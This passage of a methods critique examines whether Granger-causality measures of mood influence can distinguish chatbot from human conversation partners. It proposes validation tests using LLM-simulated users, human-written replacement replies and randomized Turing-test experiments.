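
For each conversation, Yan and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the user's messages and of the chatbot's replies. The two averages correlated on every platform, at 0.45 to 0.66 by one of their two measures. They conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies. But an offensive reply can also provoke the user, and a violent story can raise both scores. A Granger test would use the order of the messages, which the averages discard.

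The main drawback of ShareChat is that people choose which conversations to share, and they probably share funny, impressive or infuriating ones more often than dull ones. Strong reactions could therefore be overrepresented, and a high rate of influence in ShareChat might not hold for ordinary use. The result would be more credible if it also appeared in WildChat, where users agreed beforehand to have their conversations recorded.

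### A classifier without the text

A researcher who has Granger results for real conversations of both kinds can train a simple classifier on only the Granger results from semi-synthetic dialogues, then test it on those from the real conversations. If one-way influence is real, the classifier should also beat chance on the real conversations. If the influence comes from how the semi-synthetic dialogues were constructed, the classifier should do well on those dialogues but get about half of a balanced real test set right.

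The published p-values for DailyDialog imply that a simple rule should work well on this dataset. The rule labels a dialogue "human" if the partner's influence on the user is significant, and "chatbot" otherwise. It should be right in at least 82% to 88% of dialogues like the 200 that Yi and colleagues tested. That is as good as ChatbotID's 82.77% on DailyDialog, and it doesn't require an LLM to read the conversation. If the rule does much worse, those 200 dialogues were not typical of the training data.

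Real conversations would be harder to classify. If the partner's influence on the user is significant in 20% of ten-round human-human dialogues and 5% of human-chatbot ones, the same rule classifies only 57.5% of a balanced set correctly. With twenty rounds and rates of 50% and 5%, it classifies 72.5% correctly. A poor score on short conversations would therefore be weak evidence against the signal. The two classes also need the same distribution of lengths. When there is any influence, p-values tend to be lower in longer dialogues, so a classifier could otherwise exploit a difference in length between the classes.

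The nearest precedent is Bhatt and Rios's detector for older chatbots, which did modestly better than guessing when it used only the human's accommodation. It measured accommodation in wording, so the result may not apply to mood.

### Letting an LLM play the user

The central problem with the semi-synthetic data is that the user turns are fixed, and an LLM that plays the user can fix this with little effort. It receives the user's first message and the chatbot's answer, writes the next user message, and continues from there, so both sides can respond to each other. If the one-way pattern disappears, the fixed turns probably caused it. If it remains, either users don't react to chatbots or the simulated user doesn't react as a person would.

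Simulated users differ from real ones. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs the opening message and first reply from 2,000 English WildChat conversations and had them write the user's next message. They compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures, including length, sentiment and politeness, and found relatively low agreement. The real user left after the first reply in 1,239 of the 2,000 conversations, but the LLMs continued between 87% and 99% of the time.

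The low agreement is partly because people are unpredictable. Twelve of the researchers wrote 1,273 such messages, which were no closer to the real ones in vocabulary, meaning and style than the LLMs' were. The researchers did better than the LLMs on grammar and on predicting when a user would leave. For a Granger test, a simulator's messages need not match the real ones, as long as its simulated mood responds to the chatbot as strongly as a person's would. Ivey and colleagues tested only one message per conversation, so their results cannot show whether it does.

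Other studies judged simulated users by whether they seem real. In *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024), 20 people each pursued ten goals in conversation with Llama-2, and four LLMs then imitated those people. People who compared real and simulated dialogues often couldn't identify the simulated one. But the goals concerned mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where there is little mood to pass on. The choice of simulator also affected the conversations, which averaged 2.6 rounds with Llama-2 as the user and 7.6 with GPT-4.

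Longer conversations are more useful for a Granger test but harder to simulate. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated conversations of up to 6 or 12 turns from real opening messages and found that quality fell with length. If a turn is a single message, 12 turns make only six rounds, which leaves two degrees of freedom at a lag of 1.

The simulator could also produce a one-way pattern. The simulated patients that Gong and colleagues studied reacted too little to their counsellors' emotions, so researchers would first need to show that the simulator reacts normally to human partners.

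### Replacing the partner with another person

The most direct way to test the effect of the data construction is to keep the user turns fixed but have a person write the new replies. Like the LLM, the writer sees only the conversation so far. The writer answers Mara's opening message in Tom's place, and Mara's next message stays the same. No chatbot is involved, so if the partner's influence on the user still disappears, the replacement procedure is enough to remove it.

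If Yi and colleagues are right, the mean p-value from partner to user should stay near 0.01, since both speakers are human. If the replacement procedure alone produces the contrast, the p-value should rise to about 0.45, as it did with the LLM. A result in between would mean that a second person's replies resemble the original ones more than an LLM's do, and so part of the contrast comes from how LLMs write.

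Running ChatbotID on these dialogues, which contain no LLM text, would also help. If it labels them "chatbot" much more often than the originals, it has learned to recognise fixed user turns. If it labels them "human" as often as the originals, it relies on something about LLM writing or how LLMs respond to the user.

The test would take a moderate amount of work. One hundred dialogues would be enough to distinguish a mean of 0.01 from one of 0.45. At ten rounds each, they require 1,000 replies, fewer than the 1,273 messages Ivey and colleagues wrote for their comparison. But even a clear result would not show whether real chatbots influence the people who read their replies.

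### Assigning people to a human or an LLM at random

A live experiment can tell the two explanations apart. Participants are randomly assigned to chat with either a person or an LLM through the same interface. The random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in their moods, interests and reasons for chatting. They all read their partner's replies before responding, and both kinds of conversation come from the same collection. Any later difference between the groups beyond chance is therefore an effect of the partner.

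Turing-test studies already collect such data. The transcripts that Hager and colleagues used come from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which 284 participants each played eight five-minute rounds. The roles of questioner and answerer were assigned at random. Each questioner talked to a person and a machine side by side, which allows a better comparison than separate groups would because the same person reacts to both partners. The interface prevented pasting, limited messages to 300 characters and delayed the machine's answers in proportion to their length. This removes several problems with WildChat, such as long pasted passages and very long replies.

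An earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen is another source of transcripts. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) sampled 500 transcripts from more than 6,000 of that experiment's games, half with human partners and half with machine partners.

Researchers could test ChatbotID on Hager and colleagues' benchmark almost immediately, since anyone can download its 557 pairs of conversations and submit a detector's answers. Each pair contains exactly one human partner, so a detector would get no advantage from always answering "chatbot". But judging pairs is easier than judging single conversations. GPTZero was right for 89% of pairs but only 77% of single conversations.

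The benchmark also includes Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, as a control. Eliza builds its answers by matching patterns and reusing the user's keywords, so it follows the user but does not write like an LLM. GPTZero identified it in 59% of 61 pairs, little better than chance, while two recent LLMs recognised it every time. If people don't take on a chatbot's mood, conversations with Eliza should show one-way influence, and a detector that measures influence should recognise them. If ChatbotID fails on Eliza but succeeds on the LLMs, it probably relies on LLM style. Success on Eliza would be harder to interpret, because ChatbotID could also be detecting Eliza's odd answers.

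These transcripts are less suitable for measuring influence. The paired conversations that Hager and colleagues print as an example have five and seven rounds, too few for a useful Granger test on a single conversation, though a pooled regression could still work. The setting is also unlike ordinary conversation. The questioners were trying to expose a machine, and in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models". The questioners' annoyance with one partner could also carry over to the other.

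The instructions to the LLMs could also produce a one-way pattern. In 271 of the 557 pairs, the LLM had to play a student who was subdued and "always very chill". A partner with such an even mood has little emotion to pass on, however sensitive the questioner is. Hager and colleagues also kept only dialogues above a minimum length. If questioners tend to give up sooner on one kind of partner, this selection makes the two kinds of conversation less balanced.

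Random assignment also does not remove differences in writing style, because style comes with the partner. DistilBERT, a text classifier, was 78% accurate after training on the benchmark's labelled conversations. A new experiment could therefore isolate the influence on users without showing whether a detector relies on it. Testing that would still require the altered conversations and the shuffled training targets.

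### What users believe about their partner

Participants who don't know whom they are facing will form a guess, and the guess may affect their reactions. Comparing users who guessed "human" with those who guessed "chatbot" would not isolate this effect, since a friendly conversation could both improve a user's mood and make the partner seem human. The experimenter would have to vary the belief separately, by telling half of the users in each group that their partner is a person and the other half that it is a chatbot:

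| | User believes the partner is human | User believes the partner is a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | Ordinary conversation | Effect of the belief alone |
| LLM partner | Romance-baiting and similar fraud | WildChat and ShareChat |

If only the user's belief about the partner matters, one-way influence would appear in WildChat but not in fraud, where the detector is supposed to work. If the actual partner matters whatever the user believes, the signal could be useful in both. At 140 conversations per group, a study with four groups would need 560, preferably of twenty rounds or more. It would also have to deceive half of its participants and tell them the truth afterwards.

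An experimenter could also vary the LLM's tone, for instance by choosing at random before each reply whether it should be warm or matter-of-fact. The difference in users' next messages would then measure the effect of tone directly, without the assumptions of a Granger test. *The Dynamics of Delusion* calls an experiment that manipulates the chatbot the gold standard, but rules it out as unethical for studying delusions. Mild changes of tone in an everyday chat would pose much less risk.

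The two explanations predict different results for each test:

| Test | If one-way influence is real and the detector uses it | If it is a construction artifact | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange partners or shuffle rounds | More human-human dialogues get the label "chatbot" | Answers stay the same if the detector relies on style | Whether a changed answer is due to influence or incoherence |
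| Retrain with other targets | Original Granger targets beat shuffled ones on real data | No advantage on real data | How users react to chatbots |
| Granger test on real chats | Chatbots influence users less than people do | Similar influence from both | Whether the dependence is causal |
| Classifier with Granger results only | Better than chance on real data | About 50% on balanced real data | Whether ChatbotID uses the same information |
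| LLM as the user | Pattern remains, if the simulator reacts like a person | Pattern disappears | How real users react |
| Another person writes the replies | Influence on the user remains | Influence on the user mostly disappears | Whether real chatbots influence users |
| Random assignment to a human or an LLM | Users react less to the LLM's mood | Users react equally to both | Which cue a detector relies on |
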